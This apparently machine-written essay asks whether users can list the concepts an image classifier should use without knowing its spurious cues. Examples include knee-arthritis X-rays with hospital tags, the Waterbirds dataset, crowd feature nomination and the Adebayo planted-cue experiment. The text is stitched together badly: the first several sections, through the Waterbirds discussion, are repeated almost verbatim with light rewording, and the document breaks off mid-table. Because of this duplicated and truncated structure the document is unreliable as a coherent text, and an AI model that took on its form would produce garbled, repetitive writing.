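# Whether users can name a classifier's relevant concepts without knowing its spurious cues

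## Relevant concepts, spurious cues and what a user can know

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into fixed categories from examples that people have labelled. Suppose that an engineer receives a finished classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and that a hospital is about to start using it. She knows, or can learn from any radiologist, what arthritis looks like in a knee, but nobody has told her that the classifier's answers depend on a hospital tag that appears on some of the X-rays. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses her case to motivate an experiment with planted tags. Anyone who uses or checks a classifier faces the same question of how much knowing the right reasons for a label helps in finding the wrong ones.

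### Where the two kinds of knowledge come from

A concept is a feature of the input that a person can name, such as webbed feet or water in the background. A relevant concept is one that belongs to the intended category and that the classifier ought to use. Many papers call it a core feature. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) takes ten such concepts for knee arthritis from the features radiologists already use to grade the disease, including narrowed joint space, bone spurs and calcification.

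A spurious cue, also commonly called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the category. The hospital tag can predict arthritis only if the tagged X-rays come disproportionately from arthritic patients, perhaps because one contributing hospital runs a specialist clinic. This is a dataset bias, which means that the way people collected the data makes a cue predict the label.

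The engineer lacks two different kinds of knowledge. Relevant concepts follow from what the category means, so a radiologist could list them without seeing any training images, and the list would be the same if other hospitals had supplied the X-rays. Spurious cues depend on the history of the dataset, which most users never learn. *ShortKit-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, gives two examples from the literature. Chest drains served as a proxy for a collapsed lung because they are used to treat patients already diagnosed with one, and in one set of hip X-rays the identity of the scanner predicted the fracture labels perfectly. Text datasets can also contain spurious cues. In one dataset of sentence pairs, words like "never" go with the label "contradiction", which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) attributes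 to artefacts of crowdsourcing.

Spurious cues can be far from anything a specialist would think of. Koh and colleagues took their knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large research collection. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used X-rays from the same collection to train simple networks on the deliberately absurd task of predicting which patients avoid refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) quotes an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random abstainer above a random non-abstainer, so guessing gives 0.5.) A score of 0.63 is weak, but a knee X-ray should not allow better than guessing. The networks may plausibly have picked up differences in X-ray equipment, and Hill said in a report by Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray, which no radiologist would list as a sign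 of arthritis.

The line between relevant concepts and spurious cues is less clear than these cases suggest. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of shortcuts. On a causal reading, a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal. In a hypothetical example from Koh and colleagues, swelling is closely correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. Swelling would be a shortcut on a strict causal reading, though most doctors would be happy for a classifier to use it. Under Adebayo and colleagues' wording, "no meaningful connection", swelling counts as relevant and the tag as spurious. Somebody still has to decide which connections are meaningful, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this takes domain expertise.

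*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a more formal version. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, $z = (z_{core}, z_{spurious})$. During training the spurious part carries information about the label $y$ that the core part lacks; during deployment it carries none:

$$z_{spurious} \not\perp_{train} y \mid z_{core}, \qquad z_{spurious} \perp_{deploy} y \mid z_{core}$$

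The symbol $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. On this definition, whether a feature is a cue depends partly on unseen data, so an engineer who has studied the training set thoroughly may still need outside knowledge to identify the cues.

### What a list of relevant concepts can settle

Call the set of relevant concepts $R$, and the set of concepts that the classifier actually uses $M$. The cues it relies on are whatever lies in $M$ but outside $R$, written $M \setminus R$. (The reverse difference, $R \setminus M$, holds the relevant concepts that the classifier ignores. That can be a fault too, but a different one.)

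The engineer could have either of two knee classifiers. One uses joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, so $M \setminus R$ is empty. The other uses joint-space narrowing and the hospital tag, so $M \setminus R$ = {hospital tag}. Her list $R$ is the same in both cases because it describes arthritis, not the classifier, so she can't tell from $R$ alone which classifier she has. She needs information about $M$ or about the classifier's training data.

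$R$ does let her test a cue that someone else suggests. If a colleague asks whether a hospital tag is a sign of arthritis, she can answer at once. Without such a prompt, she would have to search everything outside $R$, an open-ended set that includes the scanner, the year, the patient's diet and anything else that might leave a trace in an image.

The notation idealises both the user's knowledge and the classifier. A user's list usually falls short of $R$, so subtracting it from $M$ leaves a mixture of spurious cues and relevant concepts that the user forgot. If the engineer leaves out calcification, a sound classifier that uses it will look suspect to her. $M$ is an idealisation because a network contains no list of the concepts it uses, relies on them to varying degrees, and may respond to patterns that nobody has a word for.

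The user's list of relevant concepts can be replaced by a count of how often each concept appears with the class. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) pools images of each class from three large datasets. It labels a concept spurious if the model relies on it heavily but it seldom appears in those images, and causal if the model relies on it and it appears often. This needs no expert, but co-occurrence is a rough substitute for meaning. Ducks spend much of their time on water, so a count over ordinary photographs would probably lead to water being labelled causal for a duck classifier that relies on it.

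### Birds on water and on land

A dataset might contain 200 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with bird and background matching in 95% of them. A classifier that uses only the background would label a photograph "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise.

| Group | Images | Correct answers from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 95 |
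| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 0 |
| Landbirds on land | 95 | 95 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 0 |

The classifier gets 190 of 200 right, or 95%, without using anything about the birds. It scores 0% on the two minority groups. On a test set with all four groups in equal numbers, its accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as chance.

Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure. The experimenter divides the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and cue, computes the accuracy within each group, and reports the lowest. The classifier that relies on the background has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

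Sagawa and colleagues built a real dataset, Waterbirds, on this pattern. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest), with 95% of each class on its matching background in the training set. A network trained in the standard way classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Both figures are higher than a classifier that used only the background would achieve, so the network must have used the birds themselves to some extent. In the notation above, $M$ contained both relevant concepts and a spurious cue. I expect this mixture to be harder to spot than a classifier that ignores birds altogether, because much of what the network does is right.

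## Relevant concepts, spurious cues and what a user can know

An image classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort pictures into fixed categories. Suppose an engineer receives a finished classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and a hospital is about to start using it. The classifier's answers depend on a hospital tag that appears on some of the X-rays, but nobody has told her this. She does know, or can learn from any radiologist, what arthritis looks like in a knee. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses her case to motivate an experiment with planted cues. Anyone who uses or checks a classifier faces the same question of how much knowing the right reasons for a label helps them find any wrong ones the classifier relies on.

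### Where the two kinds of knowledge come from

A concept is a feature of the input that a person can name, such as webbed feet or water in the background. A relevant concept belongs to the intended category, and the classifier ought to use it; many papers call it a core feature. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses ten such concepts for knee arthritis, including a narrowed joint space, bone spurs and calcification, all taken from what radiologists already use to grade the disease.

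A spurious cue, also commonly called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the category. The hospital tag can predict arthritis only if the tagged X-rays come disproportionately from arthritic patients, perhaps because one contributing hospital runs a specialist clinic. This is a dataset bias, which means that something in the way people collected the data makes a cue predict the label.

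Relevant concepts follow from what the category means, so a radiologist could list them without seeing the training images, and the list would be the same if the X-rays came from other hospitals. Spurious cues follow from the history of the dataset, which most users never learn. *ShortKit-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, gives examples from the literature. Chest drains served as a proxy for a collapsed lung, because the drain is a treatment and so marks patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. In a dataset of sentence pairs, words like "never" go with the label "contradiction", which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) attributes to artefacts of crowdsourcing.

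Spurious cues can be far from anything a specialist would think of. Koh and colleagues took their knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large research collection. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used X-rays from the same collection to train simple networks on the deliberately absurd task of predicting which patients avoid refried beans, or beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random abstainer above a random non-abstainer, so guessing gives 0.5.) An AUC of 0.63 is weak, but nothing in a knee should raise it above 0.5. Differences in X-ray equipment are one plausible explanation. Hill said in a report by Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray, which no radiologist would list as a sign of arthritis.

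The border between relevant concepts and spurious cues is less clear than these cases suggest. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut. On a causal reading, a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where swelling is closely correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. A strict causal reading would make swelling a shortcut, though most doctors would presumably be happy for a classifier to use it. Adebayo and colleagues use the wording "no meaningful connection", which rules out the tag but allows swelling. Someone still has to decide what is meaningful, and Adebayo and colleagues say this takes domain expertise.

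*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a more formal version. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, $z = (z_{core}, z_{spurious})$. During training the spurious part carries information about the label $y$ that the core part lacks; during deployment it carries none:

$$z_{spurious} \not\perp_{train} y \mid z_{core}, \qquad z_{spurious} \perp_{deploy} y \mid z_{core}$$

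The symbol $\perp$ denotes statistical independence. Under this definition, whether a feature is a cue depends partly on data the classifier has not yet processed. An engineer who has studied the training set thoroughly may therefore still need outside knowledge to decide whether a feature is a cue.

### What a list of relevant concepts can settle

Call the set of relevant concepts $R$, and the set of concepts that the classifier actually uses $M$. The cues it relies on are whatever lies in $M$ but outside $R$, written $M \setminus R$. (The reverse difference, $R \setminus M$, holds the relevant concepts that the classifier ignores. That can be a fault too, but a different one.)

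The engineer might have either of two knee classifiers. One uses joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, so $M \setminus R$ is empty. The other uses joint-space narrowing and the hospital tag, so $M \setminus R$ contains the tag. Her list $R$ is the same in both cases because it describes arthritis, not the classifier, so she can't tell from $R$ alone which classifier she has. She needs information about $M$ or the data that shaped it.

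With $R$, the user can check any cue that someone suggests. If a colleague asks whether a hospital tag is a sign of arthritis, she can answer at once. To find spurious cues without such suggestions, she would have to search everything outside $R$, an open-ended set that includes the scanner, the year, the patient's diet and anything else that might leave a trace in an image.

The notation idealises both the user and the classifier. A real user's list usually omits some of the concepts in $R$, so subtracting it from $M$ leaves a mixture of spurious cues and relevant concepts that the user forgot. If the engineer leaves out calcification, a sound classifier that uses it will look suspect to her. $M$ is also an idealisation, because an ordinary network contains no list of the concepts it uses, relies on them to varying degrees, and may respond to patterns that have no name.

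A count of how often each concept appears with a class can replace the user's list. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) pools images of each class from three large datasets. It labels a concept spurious if the model relies on it heavily but it rarely appears in those images, and causal if the model relies on it and it appears often. This needs no expert, but co-occurrence is a rough substitute for meaning. Ducks spend much of their time on water, so a count over ordinary photographs would probably lead to water being labelled a causal concept for ducks.

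### Birds on water and on land

A set of 200 photographs might be half waterbirds and half landbirds, with the background matching the bird in 95% of them. A classifier that uses only the background will label a photograph "waterbird" if it shows water and "landbird" otherwise.

| Group | Images | Correct answers from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 95 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 0 |
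| Landbirds on land | 95 | 95 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 0 |

It gets 190 of 200 right, or 95%, without using anything about the birds, but it scores 0% on the two minority groups. On a test set with all four groups in equal numbers, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance.

Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure. The experimenter groups the test images by combination of class and cue, computes the accuracy within each group, and reports the lowest figure. The classifier that relies on the background has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

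Sagawa and colleagues built a real dataset with this pattern, called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto oceans and lakes or onto bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each class appeared on its matching background. A network they trained in the standard way classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Both figures are higher than those of a classifier that used only the background, so the network must have used the birds themselves to some extent. In the notation above, $M$ contained both relevant concepts and a spurious cue.

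Average accuracy can stay high even when a classifier fails on the minority groups, because those groups are so small. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training data, so even total failure on this group would lower the average by little more than one percentage point.

To sort the test images by background, the experimenter must already know that the background matters, and Sagawa and colleagues say they form their groups from prior knowledge of the spurious correlation. The engineer has no such knowledge. If her test X-rays come from the same hospitals as the training set, tags included, she sees only an average that looks excellent. Worst-group accuracy measures how well a correction worked, but a user can't rely on it to reveal a cue that nobody has named. It can also mislead researchers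 a little. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares methods on Waterbirds and two other datasets. One rival method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data but dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

### Tools for looking into a classifier

An attribution map is an image that marks which pixels contributed to a classifier's output, according to a given method. A simple method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map shows where the marked pixels are, but the user has to name the concept they represent. For example, a bright patch around a duck's feet might mean webbing or the waterline.

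*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept vector, a direction in a network's internal activations that represents a concept the user chooses. For the concept "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures. The vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Moving the activations slightly along it shows whether the network's score for "zebra" rises or falls.

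A concept bottleneck model scores a list of concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into a label. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite the bone spur score and get a new prediction. However, Koh and colleagues warn that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still score its concepts accurately on a skewed validation set.

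A vision-language model places images and text in one space. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, pulling the two halves of each true pair together and pushing mismatched ones apart. If $e_i$ is the vector for an image $I$ and $e_t$ the vector for a phrase $T$, their match is the cosine of the angle between them:

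$$sim(I,T) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. With the phrase "water in the background", a user can rank a collection of bird photographs in one pass, but she has to think of the phrase first. She also has to think of the concept first when she uses concept vectors or a bottleneck model whose concepts come from her list.

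### Four things a user might be able to do

Claims that people "know" what a classifier should use, or can "spot" a bias, often run together abilities that call for quite different evidence.

A user needs only the name of the category to list concepts unaided. A birdwatcher asked about waterbirds might write down webbed feet and bill shape, and she could do so even if no classifier existed. Her answer is an attempt to identify $R$ and carries no information about $M$.

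Noticing a cue in an explanation is harder to define, because much depends on what the person has been told beforehand. Without any warning, the engineer looking at an attribution map must see the bright patch over the tag, work out what it covers and realise that the classifier shouldn't be using it. If she has been told that hospital tags might be a problem, she only has to check for them. A study participant who has not learned which cues may be present is called a blinded user.

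When a researcher shows a person a feature and asks whether it belongs to the category, the person only has to judge it, using the membership test that $R$ supplies. The researcher or the software has already found the feature, so a radiologist could reject every tag and scanner mark on the screen without having suspected any of them beforehand.

A user can identify a spurious cue by looking at a classifier's errors. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that should tell squares from ovals but relies on colour. The user sees blue squares among the correct answers and red squares among the wrong ones, and types "red". This requires images on which the cue fails; if every square in the collection were blue, there would be no errors to compare. Lee and colleagues think describing errors is easier than listing relevant concepts, at least for images, because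 much of what people know about how things look is tacit. They also argue that when a classifier mostly works, naming a few failures takes far less effort than listing every useful concept.

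## What people can list before they see the model

Researchers usually ask people for relevant concepts in order to build a classifier from them, so they report the classifier's accuracy or how the list changed. These results don't directly measure how close a list comes to $R$, the full set of relevant concepts, but together they give a fair idea of what people leave out and where they disagree.

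### First lists and later ones

In *Model Sketching*, Lam, Freitas and colleagues (2023) asked 17 machine learning practitioners to decide which internet memes a social media site should remove. Before trying the software, each participant listed at least three concepts that might matter. The software used pretrained models to score every meme on each concept, then combined the scores into a rough classifier whose mistakes participants could inspect. Over the session, each participant had 8.5 distinct ideas on average, 5.0 of which were not on the first list, and all 17 added at least one.

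The request for "at least three" concepts may have encouraged short lists, which could explain some of this growth. But the way new ideas arose suggests that people often hadn't thought of them before. One participant began with profanity, went on to racism, then noticed that much of the ethnic hatred in the sample targeted Muslims and added Islamophobia. Another found that a model built on the concepts of racism and sex flagged humorous posts, and started exploring concepts related to humour. Not all ideas proved useful, and participants left an average of 4.2 of theirs out of the model they judged best.

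The practitioners also thought of different concepts. Together they listed 136 distinct concepts, and each wrote an average of about six that nobody else did. Lam and colleagues sorted the concepts into twelve common themes, such as religion, violence and humour. The average practitioner's list covered 5.65 of these themes, fewer than half.

Participants noticed some harms that their sample of 40 memes lacked, including homophobia and transphobia. A member of the research team then labelled 170 memes from the full training set and found homophobia in only 1.8% of them and transphobia in only 1.2%. Knowing what belongs to a category can therefore help people find gaps in the data, which is different from finding spurious cues.

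### When the category itself is unclear

Some of the variation comes from the category and not from forgetfulness. Lam and colleagues had each participant label the memes as well, and on 37.5% of the memes at least a quarter of the participants disagreed with the majority. (The researchers had deliberately picked memes from a grey area.)

People can define even a simple-sounding category differently. In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) had 14 volunteers each build an image classifier for one concept, from pie charts to gourmet tuna. The volunteer who worked on stop signs counted only real signs in traffic and rejected drawings, stickers and posters, which someone else might reasonably have included. For the harder concepts, classifiers that learned from the user's own ratings outperformed those that learned from a crowd's, even when the crowd rated five times as many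 images. A crowd's list of relevant concepts may be a poor substitute for the user's if the two have different categories in mind.

People may not have a settled category in mind. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts and found that they usually start with a rough definition and refine it by looking for borderline images. The researchers built software to support this process. For "healthy food", it might show the user salads in creamy dressing, and the user decides whether they count and explains why. The software then rewrites the definition, which also serves as the prompt for a vision-language model.

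Wang and colleagues tested the software with non-experts in 18 sessions of 90 minutes each. They measured F1, a score that falls when a classifier raises false alarms or misses true cases. With the software, F1 was 10.5% higher than for a classifier built without such deliberation, and more than 3% higher than when participants refined their definitions manually. The second figure better measures what the borderline images added, since people deliberated in both conditions. This modest gain suggests that people can specify a category better after seeing hard cases.

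I expect less disagreement about knee arthritis or waterbirds, where grading schemes and field guides settle most borderline cases. So the results for memes and healthy food probably overstate how much two radiologists' lists would differ.

### How useful the nominated features are

Cheng and Bernstein (2015) measured how accurate a classifier can be when its features come from a crowd. Asking workers for features directly worked badly. For example, when asked what gives a joke popular appeal, they gave answers like "it makes me laugh". So their system, Flock, shows each worker two unlabeled examples, one from each class. The worker guesses which is which and explains the difference. Other workers condense the explanations into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a speaker's eyes shift a lot, and answer them for every example. A learning algorithm then weights the answers.

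Cheng and Bernstein ran this on six tasks. On average, 51 workers made 334 suggestions per task, and the researchers picked ten of the resulting features at random. The automatic features in the table are pairs of adjacent words for text and a summary of the colours for paintings. Guessing would score 50% on every task.

| Task | Crowd guesses the label | Automatic features | Crowd's features | Both sets of features |
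|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet or Sisley painting | 64% | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Honest or fake hotel review | 65% | 87% | 72% | 92% |
| Good or mediocre Wikipedia article | 78% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Popular or unpopular joke | 58% | 56% | 63% | 65% |
| Answer that the asker chose as best | 60% | 57% | 65% | 71% |
| Truth or lie on video | 53% | – | 61% | – |

The crowd's features beat the automatic ones on four of the five tasks that had both. They also slightly beat the kind of features a domain expert might design, by 78% to 77% on Wikipedia articles and 65% to 62% on chosen answers. These baselines were simple even for 2015, and a modern pretrained network would be much harder to beat. Still, people with no special training named features that helped predict the label.

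The fake reviews are the exception, with a large gap of 15 percentage points. The word pairs must have contained a lot of information that the crowd's ten features missed. Some of it could be genuine signs of deceit that nobody thought to mention, and some could be quirks of how the dataset's makers collected the reviews, but accuracy on the same dataset can't distinguish the two.

Features that people name themselves from training examples can also be spurious cues. The crowd's best feature for recognising a Monet was whether the painting contains flowers. Cheng and Bernstein count this as specialised knowledge, and Monet did paint many water lilies. But a classifier that relied on flowers could easily attribute a garden scene by Sisley to Monet, much as one that relies on water backgrounds can mistake a landbird for a waterbird. The workers were comparing pictures from the dataset, so they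 may have noticed a pattern that came only from which paintings it happened to contain.

People were much worse at judging how much each feature matters. For each task, ten workers ranked the ten features by importance, and Cheng and Bernstein compared the result with the features' actual correlations with the label using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau ranged from −0.184 to 0.156. For jokes, workers on average ranked repetition last, although it had the strongest correlation with popularity. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since the top five correlations for jokes ranged only from 0.09 to 0.21 and chance could reorder them in a sample of 200. Even so, a list without reliable weights does little to help a user judge whether a classifier relies far too heavily on a minor relevant concept.

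### From a concept to something a classifier can use

A person can know a concept without being able to list everything in the data that counts as an instance of it. A psychiatrist who works with patient records will easily name anxiety as relevant and the diagnosis code for generalised anxiety as a sign of it, but will find it much harder to list every related drug and procedure code. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) propose that the user supply one term for each concept, then accept or reject further terms that an algorithm suggests.

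The researchers tested this on Yelp reviews, to predict whether a restaurant has a good rating, and on hospital records, to predict whether a patient on a first antidepressant will get an atypical antipsychotic within a year. Instead of real users, they used a simulated user that accepted any suggestion fitting their concept definitions. They wrote these definitions by hand, with advice from a psychiatrist for the hospital records. The results therefore show how much work a good list might take, but not what people can name.

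On the hospital records, a simulated user who listed terms without the algorithm's help needed about 50 for some concepts to match the accuracy that the algorithm reached with ten suggestions per concept. On Yelp, the manual lists never matched the algorithm's accuracy. The simulation drew terms at random, though, and a real psychiatrist would presumably start with the most important ones. Restricting a classifier to named concepts also reduced its accuracy. Lage and Doshi-Velez's method reached 78% on Yelp and 61% on the hospital records, compared with 94% and 67% for a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) with access to all the raw features. As with the fake reviews, the random forest's extra accuracy could come from relevant details, spurious cues or both.

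In other cases the user names a sensible concept and the software handles it badly. In *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025) asked six users to help a detector find fighter jets among other aircraft, starting from the description "a jet plane". The users typed in distinguishing features, such as a sharp-pointed nose or two vertical tail fins. Average detection performance fell by 0.7% after the first round, 3.4% after the second and 6.7% after the third. The researchers suspect that adding the vector for a phrase to the vector for the class does not reliably change the class's meaning in the intended way.

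The users did better when they only had to reject concepts. The software listed ten concepts it associated with the description, and the users unticked the irrelevant ones. Performance rose by 12.8% to 17.4%. But the rejected concepts were words like "another" and "than", which users could dismiss without knowing anything about aircraft. There was only one target class, and all six users made identical choices, so this amounts to a single demonstration. Still, a list of concepts may perform poorly for reasons that have little to do with the person who wrote it.

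### Is visual knowledge too tacit to list?

Lee and colleagues argue that visual knowledge is largely tacit. If so, people should struggle to list the concepts a classifier should use. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that we know more than we can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Lee and colleagues therefore collect "negative knowledge", meaning what the model should not use, and contrast their approach with those of Lam and Stretcu, who ask what it should use.

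The nomination studies partly support this. People gave shallow answers when asked directly for features, first lists were incomplete, and content moderators needed borderline images to work out their own definitions. In each case, people did better when they had something to look at.

However, the concepts they then named were mostly ones the model should use. Lam's participants, for example, added humour and Islamophobia after seeing a rough model's mistakes. Flock's paired examples had a similar effect without showing any model errors. Concrete examples may therefore help people more than the switch from relevant concepts to failures does. To test this, someone would have to show two groups the same errors and ask one group what the model should use and the other what it should ignore.

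Flock's results also allow a more direct test. If people's knowledge of a category is largely tacit, their snap judgements should be more accurate than a classifier built from the features they can put into words. Instead, the classifier was more accurate on five of the six tasks, and the two tied on Wikipedia articles. I don't think this refutes Lee and colleagues, because they have intuitive visual tasks in mind, and hardly anyone is good at detecting lies or telling Monet from Sisley. Almost everyone can recognise a duck, and a classifier built from ten features people can name would probably do worse than a child. The tacit-knowledge argument is most plausible for such everyday categories. It is weaker for arthritis, because radiologists have had to put their criteria into words to teach and grade it.

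Lee and colleagues report that non-experts in their user study found useful descriptions of failures, but that some feedback was too generic and some users noticed only very conspicuous errors. They also say their method doesn't suit failures that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

### How hidden cues came to light

In several well-known cases, researchers found a spurious cue by testing a finished classifier, but people could fairly easily have suspected some of those cues beforehand.

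In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University. Radiologists know what pneumonia looks like, but the important fact here was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The researchers also showed that a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Anyone could have found the difference in pneumonia rates without a network by counting the labels at each hospital.

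In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) drew possible confounders from hospital records. These covered patients' traits and how the hospital had handled each X-ray, including the scanner model and whether the order had priority. Their network predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they balanced the test set so that patient traits no longer predicted a fracture, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they balanced the hospital variables as well, it fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Networks could also identify the scanner model perfectly from the image.

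COVID-19 classifiers had a similar weakness, because developers often took images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports that AUC fell from 0.995 to about 0.70 on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including text markers near the edge of the image. A radiologist could reject these cues as easily as the hospital tag on the knee X-rays.

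Melanoma detection is the clearest case of experts knowing a likely spurious cue in advance. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with ink before surgery, so ink can correlate with melanoma in a collection of clinical photographs. They knew about this cue from how the photographs are made in their own practice rather than from what a melanoma looks like. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) compared a classifier's answers on images of the same 130 lesions with and without markings. The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign when they were unmarked, but only 45.8% when they were marked.

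*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier for a widely used set of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a visible tag naming their source, and attribution maps showed that the classifier relied on it. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it. Test pictures from the same collection also carried the tag, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

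These discoveries and the nomination studies involved different people and different classifiers, so the idea that people know relevant concepts better than spurious cues rests on comparing separate studies. Kim, Karker and colleagues come closest to collecting both lists from the same people, because their users also typed in features that fighter jets lack, such as passenger windows. But passenger windows are a real feature of airliners, not a coincidence in the dataset.

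The comparison also has a selection problem. If a dermatologist sees the ink in a batch of training images and has it cropped out, there is no failure to report, so the published cases probably understate how well people anticipate cues. In a fairer test, radiologists would list, before training, both what a classifier should use and what else in the data might reveal the label. Researchers would then check both lists against the finished model.

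## Testing a model with only the concepts already known

Most of the discoveries described above came from outside the list of relevant concepts, from hospital records or a tag in the corner of a photograph. The engineer with the knee classifier may have only that list. She could still test the classifier on every concept in it and hope to see odd results if the classifier relies on a hospital tag. For instance, if it relies partly on the tag instead of joint space, a test of joint space might show this. To find out whether such tests would work, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues, then examined which explanations would have alerted someone who didn't know about the cues.

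### Planting the cues

The planted cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a Gaussian blur over the image background. Adebayo and colleagues class the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible.

The researchers used three datasets. The first has 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorts into five stages of bone age, from infancy to post-puberty. The second has 5,778 training X-rays of knees, which the network grades for arthritis from 0 to 4. The third has photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers trained both a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a much larger standard one.

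The researchers pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty training class and onto no others, so a network can recognise that class from the tag alone. Real spurious cues are seldom so reliable, so a method that misses planted cues would probably have trouble detecting weaker ones too.

A planted cue doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, so the researchers measured its effect with a spurious score. They take images without the cue that the model assigns to some class other than $j$, the class that carried the cue in training. They add the cue $c$ to each image and count how often the answer changes to $j$:

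$$SC_{c,j} = P\big[\,\text{model}(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \text{model}(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them. Its spurious score is then 180/200, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They acknowledge that a normal model may still rely on something else in the data, because the test checks only for the planted cues.

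The spurious score is itself a good detector. An engineer who suspected tags could compute it in an afternoon, but she would need to know which cue to paste.

### Attribution maps with and without the cue

The researchers tested four kinds of attribution map. The gradient map is the pixel-by-pixel derivative described earlier. SmoothGrad averages this map over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop works backwards from the class score to the pixels and lets only positive signals through.

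They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Below, $S$ is this similarity, $E_{spu}$ and $E_{norm}$ are the maps of a spurious and a normal model, and $x_{cue}$ and $x_{clean}$ are an image with and without the cue. The ideal map, $x_{gt}$, marks only the cue.

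| Measure | Definition | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
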